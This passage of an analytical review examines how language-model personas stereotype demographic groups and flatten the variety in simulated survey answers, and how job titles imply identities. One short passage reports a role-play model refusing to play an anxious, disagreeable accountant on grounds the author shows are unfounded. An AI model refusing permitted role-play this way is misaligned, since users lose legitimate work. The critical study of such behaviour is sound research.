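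The comparison isn't entirely even, because the models' prompts opened with the persona's race, an extra cue to mention it, while the participants got only the questions. Researchers who use such personas create the same mismatch in practice, though, when they replace a person who has said nothing about race with a prompt that begins with it. The human sample was also small, with 21 to 28 people in each of the five groups.

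Real people often described themselves through their jobs and families, while the models described them through their race. Across races, people used everyday words such as "work", "family", "day" and "people", and their frequent terms also included "kids" and "husband". Identity theory would predict something like this, since it holds that people describe themselves largely through their roles.

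### Changing the prompt

The wording of the prompt makes a considerable difference. Lutz and colleagues applied the Marked Personas method to five open-weight models, with 15 combinations of race and gender. They used nine types of prompt, each pairing a direct, third-person or interview format with descriptors, categories or names. They collected 100 replies for each persona prompt and counted the marked words.

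The interview format and names both reduced the number of marked words in self-descriptions in all five models. Fewer Black personas spoke of strength and resilience, and fewer non-White personas spoke of heritage and culture. Nonbinary personas still had the most marked words and the least variety, and the results for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were also poor. Larger models did no better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the worst results, and the much smaller OLMo-2-7B had the best.

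Some models switched language. When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, Gemma-3-27B wrote 69.5% of the self-descriptions in another language, but it never switched in the interview format. Llama-3.1-8B, given plain descriptors, switched more often in the interview format, for 12.6% of Hispanic personas compared with 8.3% under a direct assignment.

Lutz and colleagues suggest that explicit labels call up the stereotypes that accompany them in the training text. The interview prompt contains the same labels, but in a conversation where someone gives their race and gender in answer to questions. This may make the labels seem like two facts about a person instead of the purpose of the prompt.

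Names may reduce stereotypes partly because the model sometimes fails to link them to the intended group. Some surnames common among Black Americans produced French characters, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. Such a portrait avoids stereotypes about Black Americans because it doesn't portray a Black American. The variety scores for names are also inflated, since the researchers used ten different names per group but repeated the same descriptor in the other prompts. In the best model, the interview format brought survey answers closer to those of real groups when the prompt stated the group explicitly, but names alone did not. The evidence for the interview format is therefore stronger.

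### When a typical portrait is the aim

All these studies treat it as a fault when a persona is too typical of its label. But when users ask for a role, typical behavior is often what they want. A nurse persona in a training exercise should check a patient's identity before giving a drug, because that is part of a nurse's job. The more reliably the persona does this, the better the simulation. The standard comes from the duties of the job, so it would hold even if many real nurses were careless.

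Being Asian or being a woman comes with no such duties, so a "typical" Asian woman is typical only in a statistical sense, and a portrait that combines many typical traits describes very few people. If five unrelated traits are each true of 60% of a group, fewer than 8% of its members have all five. A model that puts all five into every portrait presents an uncommon combination as the norm. The texts that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected suggest that the traits used to portray race are each true of even less than 60% of a group, since people of different races described themselves in much the same terms.

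The claim that the typical member is a fiction is weaker for identities that consist partly of beliefs. Most Republicans share some opinions, and most practising Muslims share some practices. But these opinions and practices justify only the parts of a portrait that follow from them, and not unrelated details such as a Republican's pickup truck.

Each of the studies above tests the contrast between roles and identities in a different way, but none scored portraits of a pirate, a nurse or a priest for caricature.

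Caricature is easiest to justify for a pirate persona. Someone who asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate wants the parrot and the rolling r's, and would be disappointed by a realistic account of scurvy and unpaid wages. The result would probably score high on both parts of CoMPosT, and here that would be a success. The caricature is acceptable because the user wants a stock character from adventure stories and few people will ever judge a real pirate by it, not because piracy is a role. A comic "typical Mexican" would be just as much a stock character, but millions of real people would have to live with the stereotype.

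If a user asks a nurse persona about wound care, a typical answer is a good one. But if the user asks the persona to describe itself, the model has to invent a person, and neither the prompt "You are a nurse" nor the duties of nursing determine whether that person is a woman, is endlessly patient or went into the job to help others. The model is then portraying the nurse as a member of a category, so the objections to "resilient" also apply to describing the nurse as "selfless".

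A word that stereotypes a demographic identity can accurately describe a social role. "Faith" is a distinguishing word for Middle Eastern personas, and Cheng and colleagues object to it because many Middle Eastern people aren't devout. A priest's account of an average day should mention faith, because a priest's job is to lead worship. But a simulated priest who answers a question about laptops with a sermon is a caricature by the CoMPosT definition.

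### Occupations as caricatures

These cases partly support the objection that models caricature occupations as well, and there is some direct evidence for it. *A Day in Their Shoes* (2025) tested interactive stories, written by a language model, that let readers spend a day in a stigmatized job. Some readers found the portrayals too simple or short on detail. Readers often noticed the surface of a job, such as the danger of firefighting, and overlooked the skill involved. They felt more empathy for the workers but became more reluctant to do the work.

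Models also favour some jobs over others when they generate characters. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared the characters' occupations with worldwide employment figures. Software engineers, product managers and teachers were overrepresented, while farm labourers and machine operators were much too rare. The researchers trace this to books and other texts, which mention higher-status jobs more often. The comparison doesn't show how models portray a farm labourer when a prompt asks for one.

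Both social roles and demographic identities can be caricatured. If every story portrays cleaners as humble and exhausted, cleaners have much the same complaint as Black women whom every story portrays as resilient. The relative size of the two problems is unknown because neither Marked Personas nor CoMPosT included occupations. A fair test would score generated portraits of nurses and plumbers with the same methods and compare them with what real nurses and plumbers write.

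Thin portraits of social roles and of demographic identities still need different corrections. A portrait of a firefighter improves with more detail about firefighting, such as how a crew reads smoke or decides that a roof is unsafe. A portrait of a Latina woman needs details that her ethnicity doesn't predict, such as a dislike of dancing or a job in insurance, because models arrived at salsa and abuela by adding more about being Latina. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers and specialists made a related request for varied portrayals that show what people with Down syndrome can do as well as what they find hard, which a model can't work out from the diagnosis alone.

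## Simulated survey respondents: an identity as a population

A pollster who asks a "Muslim woman" persona whether taxes should rise is using the label to name a population, and the simulation succeeds only if its answers vary the way that population's answers do. Muslim women disagree about taxes, so a hundred identical answers would misrepresent them, however reasonable the answer was. By contrast, someone who asks a tax lawyer persona whether a home office is deductible wants the same good answer every time.

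### What a faithful simulation looks like

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B support some policy. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who support the policy. Half of the population supports it, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.1², or 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the variance, and the other 96% comes from disagreement within the groups.

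Now suppose a model always gives the majority answer of the group in its prompt. Every A persona supports the policy and every B persona opposes it, so group membership explains 100% of the variance in its answers. The model still predicts about 60% of individuals correctly, which is the highest accuracy possible from group membership alone.

The table compares this model with one that answers yes half the time regardless of the group, and one that answers yes as often as real members of the group do.

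| | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Variance explained by group | Individuals it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 4% | |
| Model that ignores the group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Model that gives the majority answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Model that matches each group | 60% | 40% | 50% | 4% | 52% |

The faithful model, in the last row, gets fewer individuals right than the majority-answer model (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). It gives the minority answer 40% of the time, usually for someone who holds the majority view. A researcher who chooses the model with the best individual accuracy will therefore choose the caricature. All three models get overall support exactly right, so only the spread of answers within each group distinguishes the faithful one.

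### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, argued that a language model has many biases instead of one, and that a suitable prompt can select those of a particular group. They called the match between a model's patterns and a group's patterns "algorithmic fidelity". To create simulated respondents, which they called "silicon samples", they turned each real survey participant's answers into a first-person backstory, which GPT-3, a model from 2020, then continued.

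In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. In another, GPT-3 completed a sentence about how a survey participant had voted for president. Its answers matched the participants' reported votes 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although its training text ended in 2019.

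These are good results, but the backstories contained much more than the usual demographics. Along with race, gender and age, they gave the person's party, ideology, church attendance and interest in politics. Telling a model that someone is a strong Republican nearly tells it how they voted. Simulated and real votes agreed 97% of the time for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of the time for independents, and in 2020 the correlation between the two among independents was 0.02.

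The scoring also hid how varied the simulated votes were. Argyle and colleagues used the majority-answer rule from the example above, counting any probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote, so a persona with a 55% chance of voting for Trump became a Trump voter. Across the whole sample, GPT-3's figure for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, close to the participants' 40.4%. Its figure for Trump in 2020 was 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among participants, an error large enough to predict the wrong winner in many elections.

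Their hardest test gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulated associations differed from the human ones by only −0.026 on average. GPT-3 had evidently learned a lot about how American political attitudes relate to each other. But a prompt with eleven of someone's answers gives the model much more information about that person than "You are a Muslim woman" does.

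### From a group's spread to its most common answer

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured the spread of answers directly. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each option. They then compared these distributions with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups within it. Their alignment score for one question is

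A = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the answer scale that would turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1. In the two-group example, the faithful model scores 1, the model that ignores the group scores 0.9 and the majority-answer model scores 0.6. A model that caricatures a group can thus do worse than one that knows nothing about it.

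All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They used three kinds of prompt and kept whichever worked best for each question, which favours the models. Most models moved modestly closer to the group in the prompt, but models that had represented some groups better than others continued to do so.

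Part of the disagreement with Argyle and colleagues comes from the choice of model. They used a GPT-3 trained only to predict text, whereas the extreme concentration appeared in a model that was later trained on feedback, as most chat models are. But an untuned model can get a high alignment score without having learned a group's opinions. Of the nine models, the small model ada matched political moderates best, at 0.82, but it was also the only one that steering did not help. It may simply have spread its probability widely across the answers, which scores well on this measure.

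*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) raised further doubts. Its persona prompts failed to recover regression coefficients already known from human data, according to *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026). A regression coefficient here is the difference in answers associated with an attribute. In the two-group example, the coefficient for group membership is 20 points among real people and 100 points in the majority-answer model. A social scientist who used the model's answers would conclude that the groups were five times as far apart as they are. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) also cites Bisbee's team for the finding that simulated answers lack the variety found within real groups.

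### How much a persona can explain

If a label is only weakly related to people's answers, even a perfect model can't use it to predict those answers well. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how strong this relation is with ordinary regressions on human data. They used ten datasets that contained people's judgments of texts, such as whether a text was toxic, polite or ironic, along with facts about those people. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the judgments. For the 2012 US presidential vote, the figure was 72%.

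The variables behind the 72% included attitudes and behaviour as well as standard demographics, so the figure shouldn't be read as the predictive power of demographics alone. American voting is also unusually predictable because the parties are so polarized, whereas how rude an email sounds depends much more on the email and the individual reader than on the reader's demographics.

Hu and Collier then gave models the same facts about 600 survey respondents and had them predict answers to 21 questions, with two versions of the persona for each. One of the best models, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained almost none of it. On three of four text-judgment datasets, GPT-4's predictions explained slightly less of the human variation with the persona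 than without it.

A model can simulate a group faithfully even when group membership explains little of the variance in answers. Membership explains 4% of the variance in the worked example, and the faithful model reproduces exactly that. A low figure means only that the label is a weak predictor of any one person's answers, so most of the variety has to come from something else. A good simulation would keep that variety, but Hu and Collier suggest that models tend to portray a group as uniform.

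### Misportrayal and flattening

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a persona reasons like a member of the group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) therefore compared free-text answers from people and models. The study recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, and disability. In July and August 2023, it put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, with an instruction to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity living in America. Each model gave 100 answers per identity and question.

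The researchers sorted their nine questions by why someone might want an identity persona to answer them:

- One question was about the identity itself, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today.
- Two were about politics. For each kind of identity, the researchers chose the two topics on which survey answers differed most between groups.
- Three were annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic.
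- Three were meant only to produce varied ideas, for example about the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities.

The researchers use "misportrayal" to mean that a persona resembles an outsider's imitation of a group more than the group itself. To test for it, they collected answers from members speaking for themselves and from outsiders imitating them, such as a White person answering as a Black person. They then compared the four models' answers with both sets on six measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per question.

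On the question about the identity itself, the "White person" persona was significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision in 18, and the nonbinary persona in 16. On the two political questions, the nonbinary persona was closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision and the Generation Z persona in 27 each, the woman persona in 26, and the White persona in 15.

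For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person has no particular reason to mention blindness when asked about immigration, but a sighted person imagining being blind might well start with it.

Wang and colleagues think the training text is the cause. Online writing rarely states its author's race or disability, so an outsider may well have written a text that names a group. Markedness would explain the White persona, since White people seldom mention being White. Other people often write about blind and nonbinary people. If this explanation is right, names should work better than labels, since people's names often accompany what they write. The models' Black personas mostly moved closer to real Black participants when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre,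 though they still did not fully match them. Names made less difference for White personas.

The six measures all use the same answers, so the counts don't come from six independent tests. The counts also show only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. The effect did not appear on the annotation tasks, where both people and personas varied little by identity. Wang and colleagues accept that personas may be permissible in some annotation work, for instance when human labels would cost too much.

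All four models flattened the groups on nearly every measure, with 100 answers from a persona varying less than 100 answers from real members of the group. Answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a rating scale. The scale comparison is slightly uneven because participants rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', but measures based on the text itself also showed less variety. Nonbinary personas, for example, repeatedly described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while one real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they", and another about who counts as nonbinary.

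More randomness didn't restore the missing variety. The researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then to 1.4, where it wrote nonsense. Its words were as varied as people's only at 1.4, and even then its responses were less varied in meaning on every measure.

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, can't fully explain flattening, though Wang and colleagues blame it because it rewards more likely text. Cross-entropy penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the word that came next, and a model minimizes the penalty by matching real frequencies. If 60% of texts continue one way and 40% another, the ideal prediction is 60/40. Feedback training is a more likely cause, given what Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003. But Wizard Vicuna's answers were also flatter than people's, even though its developers had removed moralizing replies from its training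 data.

For questions meant only to produce varied ideas, Wang and colleagues compared identity labels with personality types, political leanings, star signs and short random profiles, such as someone with a cat called George. Every model could reach its widest range of ideas without labels for race, gender, age or disability, and the random profiles did best for three of the four models. The profiles had an advantage on one measure, because the models often worked the extra details into their answers. Identity labels added clichés, such as when GPT-4 opened replies to a friend with "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man. Wang and colleagues also argue that using identity labels merely for variety encourages people to see group differences as innate.

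### Exaggerating some differences and erasing others

The same models make groups too different and people too similar, and a second question in the worked example shows how both can happen. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B support another policy. The majority-answer model says yes for everyone, so a real gap of 30 points disappears. On the original question, with 60% and 40% in favour, the model turned a gap of 20 points into one of 100. The simulated gap depends on whether the label changes the most likely answer, and the size of the real difference hardly matters.

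Real models are usually less rigid than this, but some come close. In the flood and protest scenarios described earlier, GPT-4o agents in the same group sometimes chose nearly unanimously. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues looked for both effects in large simulated populations in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026). They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes including age, religion, occupation, politics and personality, and gave them to eight models, mostly open-weight ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

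The exaggeration appeared on a personality questionnaire. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of five traits, such as neuroticism. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between high and low personas in standard deviations, the typical spread within each set. For Qwen3-32B, the gap averaged 13.7 standard deviations. They note that human groups usually differ on such traits by 0.1 to 0.5, and that a gap of 2 already counts as "huge".

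That comparison is too harsh, because these personas were instructed to differ on the trait being tested. A fairer one would compare people in the top third for a trait with people in the bottom third. If the trait follows a bell curve, the gap between them is about 4.1 standard deviations. Two models came close to this figure, one fell well below it, and the other five ranged from 7.7 to 13.7. Those five still exaggerated the gap a great deal, mainly because personas with the same assigned level gave nearly the same answers.

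On 131 moral dilemmas, by contrast, the personas' political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. The models may have erased a real political divide, but Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. The prompt also told the model to judge as an impartial observer, and the dilemmas were about whether the narrator or someone else was in the wrong, which may not divide people by party. However, Qwen3-4B gave all 1,144 personas the same rating on 17 of the dilemmas, and it is hard to imagine such a varied group agreeing unanimously on any of them.

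The two effects also aren't tied to particular types of model. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, chose the neutral option for 83.7% of the personality items but used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral dilemmas. Even with 1,100 personas, the simulated population's personality results were still far less varied than those of the human sample, so if a company sells access to a million synthetic respondents, they may all fall into the same few clusters.

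*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) used human answers to test whether pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in real life also disagree strongly when a model plays them. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement was weak or negative on every task. For GPT-4o's ratings of websites it was −0.37, so groups with larger real disagreements tended to get more similar personas. This is worse than magnifying or shrinking real differences uniformly, which a researcher could correct for.

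A simulation can match a group's answers to each question and still misrepresent how those answers go together. Suppose half of a group supports higher taxes and half supports a border wall, and the two halves barely overlap. A simulation could match both figures but assign the two opinions at random, so that its members hold combinations that are rare in reality. Williams and colleagues tested for this problem using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared Phi-3, given persona prompts, with models that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts associated with each group. The trained models came closer to the groups' answers on single questions, while the persona prompts did slightly better at reproducing how answers to different questions go together across groups. Neither method reproduced those connections well.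 This result is compatible with Argyle and colleagues' success with eleven known answers, because a prompt that says only "conservative" gives the model much less information.

### Which attributes help

If a single label gives too little information about a person, researchers can add more facts. Fröhling and colleagues tested six ways to choose those facts. They used six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and four general surveys from Germany and the United States. From each survey they took 20 questions, half contested and half with near-consensus. For each question, they built each persona from five of a respondent's answers to other questions.

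Personas helped most on contested questions. Without a persona, a model tends to repeat its default answer, which is a decent guess only when nearly everyone agrees. The simplest way to choose the five facts was to take the survey answers that correlated most strongly with the question. This also worked best, ahead of having the model pick the facts it rated most important.

The facts that correlate with an opinion needn't be demographic. Fröhling and colleagues classed 52 of the 582 variables in the German General Social Survey as sociodemographic and 224 as attitudes. A persona chosen by correlation could therefore consist largely of other opinions, such as "trusts the courts and worries about immigration". Fröhling and colleagues also cite research in which simulations built from interviews or detailed survey answers predicted people's responses significantly better than those given only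 age, gender, race and political ideology.

However, the study measures success by comparing the answers of the whole simulated population with those of the whole real one. The majority-answer model in the worked example would score perfectly on this measure, with 50% overall support, while getting both groups badly wrong. So the study shows that relevant facts make the totals more accurate, but not that they improve the portrayal of any group.

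Adding more attributes to a persona does not always bring a model closer to human annotators. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five annotation tasks, using five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement with the human annotators usually peaked at one to three attributes, and the prompt with all of them was never the best. For toxicity, Mistral-7B's agreement (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose from 0.28 without a persona to 0.32 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25.

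Some of the advantage of short prompts is luck, since there are 56 ways to choose three of eight attributes but only one way to choose all eight. But the full prompt also did significantly worse on toxicity for most models, which chance alone wouldn't explain. Similarly, when Bhattacharyya and colleagues predicted consumer behaviour, personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts.

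Kamruzzaman and colleagues also included the annotator's occupation in two of the tasks, which allows a small comparison with identity labels. For politeness, occupation was the most useful single attribute for Gemma3-12B, while the other four models did best with no attributes. For offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped. I see no sign in these results that naming someone's job is generally a better or worse way to predict their judgments than naming their gender or race.

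Surveys also treat people with the same job as members of a group, as when they ask teachers about their pay. But many questions for a persona based on an occupation have one good answer, while far fewer do for a persona like "Muslim woman", so a distribution of answers is needed much more often for identities than for roles.

One refusal in Xiao and colleagues' study shows a model mixing up the two standards. HER-32B, a role-play model, declined to play an accountant who had no education, was highly neurotic and wasn't very agreeable, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. The objection about education is reasonable, since an accountant needs to know accounting. But the model also objected that such a temperament might not suit a stable accounting career. An accountant's duties don't require a calm or pleasant personality, and a survey of accountants that left out the anxious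 and irritable ones would misrepresent the profession.

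## Labels that combine role and identity

The strongest objection to treating social roles and demographic identities separately is that each kind of label suggests some of the other. "You are an accountant" doesn't mention a gender, an age or a race, but most readers will picture a specific person, and a model that has to write the accountant's life story must choose these attributes. If "nurse" suggests a woman and "woman" suggests a nurse, then an experiment that compares the two labels can't show whether the role or the identity caused a difference in the results.

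### The expected doctor

In the 1940s, the sociologist Everett Hughes, who coined the term "master status", distinguished what qualifies someone for a job from the other traits people expect them to have. As Mennerick restates it in *Ethnic Occupational Statuses*, a licence to practise medicine makes someone a physician, but Americans also expected a physician to be white, male, Protestant and of "American" stock. Hughes called these expectations auxiliary traits. Some patients would be surprised by a physician who lacked them.

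Hughes's 1945 article, "Dilemmas and Contradictions of Status", is about people who are licensed for a profession but don't fit others' expectations of who practises it, such as a Black doctor in a segregated country. Anyone who meets this doctor has to decide whether to respond to the profession or to the race. A person's master status is the one that others usually respond to. According to *The Origins and Evolution of Everett Hughes's Concept* (2017), scholars seldom used the term "master status" until the 1970s, when they took it up to discuss race, and later gender and many other traits.

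Mennerick noticed that auxiliary traits can also come from a minority's own expectations. Italians expected an Italian American doctor who treated them to speak their language and stay in the neighbourhood. Some of these doctors moved their offices to a more prestigious part of town and had to come back for lack of patients, even though Italians were willing to see non-Italian doctors there. Italians had no similar expectations of an Italian American chemist. Mennerick's explanation is that doctors, politicians and union leaders, unlike chemists, serve people directly and need the community's support.

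Being Italian gave the "Italian doctor" obligations to particular people, which is what distinguishes a social role, but for the "Italian chemist" it was only a fact about family background.

### Stereotypes that start as jobs

Under Eagly's social role theory, the objection also applies in the other direction, from identity to role. If people mostly see women looking after children, which calls for care, they will conclude that women are caring by nature. On this account, gender stereotypes are largely descriptions of what a role requires, applied to the group that people usually see in it.

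Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, tested the idea on 240 people at Purdue University. Each participant read about "an average woman" or "an average man" who had a full-time job, looked after a home and children, or had no stated occupation. They then rated this person on traits the researchers called communal, such as kindness and warmth, and agentic, such as independence and competitiveness. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

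| | Employee | Homemaker | No occupation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, communal | 3.31 | 4.22 | 3.81 |
| Man, communal | 3.39 | 4.11 | 3.03 |
| Woman, agentic | 3.69 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| Man, agentic | 3.40 | 2.90 | 3.46 |

When no occupation was given, participants rated the woman 0.78 points more communal than the man. Between two homemakers or two employees, the gap was about a tenth of a point, too small to be significant. Participants seem to have assumed a role when none was given, since they estimated the average woman's chance of having a full-time job at 56.5% and the average man's at about 80%.

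Gender still had some effect. Participants rated the employed woman as more agentic than the employed man, contrary to the stereotype, and a later experiment suggested that they thought of women as having chosen to work. Eagly and Steffen had also expected rank to matter, since women more often held junior jobs, but their first two experiments didn't support this. People in junior posts seemed less assertive than their bosses but no kinder.

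*Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* (Koenig and Eagly, 2014) extended the theory to groups defined by race, age, income, education and politics. The researchers first asked people which jobs each group was unusually common in. For Hispanics, the answers included lawn maintenance, fast food and cleaning. The answers were fairly accurate. For the 14 groups the researchers could check against official statistics, members were on average 1.93 times as common in the named jobs as in the whole workforce.

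Participants then rated the groups and the jobs on the same traits. A group's warmth rating correlated with the average warmth rating of its typical jobs at 0.71 to 0.73 across three samples, and the correlations for agency and competence were 0.87 to 0.90. When the researchers randomly paired groups with other groups' jobs, the correlations averaged about zero.

The causation behind these correlations could also run the other way, since people may think nurses are warm because most nurses are women. When Koenig and Eagly described a group's typical jobs as changing in the future, participants' predictions about its traits matched the new jobs more than the present stereotype. *Role, Status or Cooperation?*, in Contexts, describes later experiments in which Koenig and Eagly invented groups of warriors and caretakers, or hunters and healers, so that participants could have no prior opinion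 of them. The groups' roles shaped the stereotypes, but so did their status and how cooperative they were.

Social role theory supports the objection less than it seems to. Koenig and Eagly themselves distinguish roles from groups because a role belongs to a setting. A teacher visiting another city has few duties there as a teacher, but people treat a man as a man wherever he goes. The theory also covers some identities better than others. Participants couldn't agree on typical jobs for some of the 45 groups, including Muslims, atheists, Democrats and physically disabled people. "Muslim woman" probably suggests a particular job less strongly than "Hispanic" does. The theory also has trouble explaining why ChatGPT-3.5 did so badly on exams with a physically disabled persona, since there is no agreed typical job that could have produced the stereotype.

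### What models add to a job title

Language models learn from text by people who hold these expectations, so a job title should make them more likely to generate a particular gender and race. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by asking GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate profiles of people in 41 occupations in the United States. Each profile included a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Three of the models wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation and DeepSeek wrote 1,000, each in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't balance one profile against the last. The researchers compared the results with official employment figures for 2023.

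Averaged over occupations and models, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

The official statistics let one person count as both White and Hispanic, but fewer than 1% of the generated people had more than one label, which is largely why the four gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero. If the Hispanic personas could also have counted as White, the White shortfall would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The Black shortfall has much less to do with this overlap. It is also more serious, because Black workers make up a far smaller share of the workforce. In GPT-4's output, Black personas almost disappeared from many occupations and remained mainly among security guards and bus drivers.

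The averages also don't show how uniform the profiles were within each occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 gave the same gender to 99% of them. These three models behave like the majority-answer model in the survey example. Gemini varied more, and its mix of races was on average about as diverse as the real workforce's, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

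The models' choices weren't always stereotypical. In the official figures 23% of chefs are women, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, when the real figure is 20%. DeepSeek overstated the share of librarians who are Asian by 82 percentage points, which no obvious stereotype would explain. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender differed from the official figures, and 20 of those 27 had a majority of women. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that training for diversity overcorrected some models. A job title does lead a model to assign an identity, but researchers can't predict which one from census data or stereotypes.

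Salary was one of the seven fields. In occupations where a model had generated both men and women, the median salary gap between them was zero for three of the four models. The real gap in those occupations was $7,592 a year in men's favour. This suggests that the three models attached a gender to the job and then set the salary by the job alone.

The audit used a single prompt, which made the models state an identity every time. A model that plays a housekeeper and explains how to get red wine out of a carpet doesn't have to specify the housekeeper's ethnicity. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether an unstated identity would change the advice.

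### Whether an implied gender does anything

Zheng and colleagues have some evidence on whether the gender an occupation implies, but doesn't state, affects accuracy on exam questions. They took the percentage of male workers in 65 of their occupations from US census data and tested whether it predicted a model's accuracy. The coefficient was close to zero and not significant (p = 0.56). A model answering as a member of a mostly female occupation did about as well as one answering as a member of a mostly male occupation.

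This counts against the objection, but less than it seems to. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT-3.5, even an explicit "woman" persona showed no significant overall loss of accuracy. If stating a gender outright barely changes a model's exam results, we shouldn't expect the gender implied by "nurse" to change them either. The test would be more informative with an identity that does lower accuracy, or with a task where gender matters, such as a self-description. The small differences between masculine, feminine and gender-neutral family roles don't add much either, because only two of the roles were neutral, compared with seven masculine and seven feminine.

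Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, found a task where stating a gender did affect scores. They turned relationship problems from a Reddit advice forum into multiple-choice questions and gave models a gender either directly ("You are a male") or through a role ("You are a mother"). Models told directly that they were male generally scored higher than those told they were female, but this advantage disappeared when the gender came through a role.

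The male advantage may not mean much, because the test probably rewards bluntness. GPT-3.5 wrote the "correct" answers from the most popular Reddit replies, and disagreeable personas also did well. But the contrast between stated and implied gender is still informative, since both versions were tested on the same questions. It suggests either that "mother" signals gender more weakly than the word "female" does, or that the other meanings of "mother" outweigh that signal. The results fit both explanations, because nobody varied role and gender independently, for example by testing a male and a female salesperson.

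### Mathematicians with task lists

Studies that compare roles and identities should be able to settle how much each contributes, provided the two kinds of prompt are otherwise alike. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, show how easily the prompts end up differing in other ways. The researchers had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models play four games that economists use to study people. In the dictator game, for example, the player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say. In the bomb risk game, the player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a dollar for each, but gets nothing if one of the opened boxes contains the bomb. The four games gave five decisions because the ultimatum game has two parts to play.

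Each model made each decision 100 times without a persona and 100 times with each of 14 personas. Occupations changed the average choice significantly in 58 of 120 tests (48.3%), and demographic personas did so in 42 of 160 (26.3%). At first glance, roles seem to affect a model's preferences nearly twice as often as identities do.

But the demographic and occupational prompts differed in several ways at once. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant." For a demographic persona, the researchers added a word or short phrase, as in "You are a helpful Asian assistant." For an occupation, they replaced the whole sentence with "You are a mathematician" and added a list of the mathematician's core and supplemental tasks, such as addressing the relationships of quantities and designing encryption systems.

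The occupation prompts were much longer, which gave the model more to react to. They also replaced the default assistant, whereas the Asian persona was still an assistant. And they dropped the word "helpful", which might affect how much money a model gives a stranger. Any of these changes could have produced the gap between 48% and 26%, even if the difference between roles and identities had no effect.

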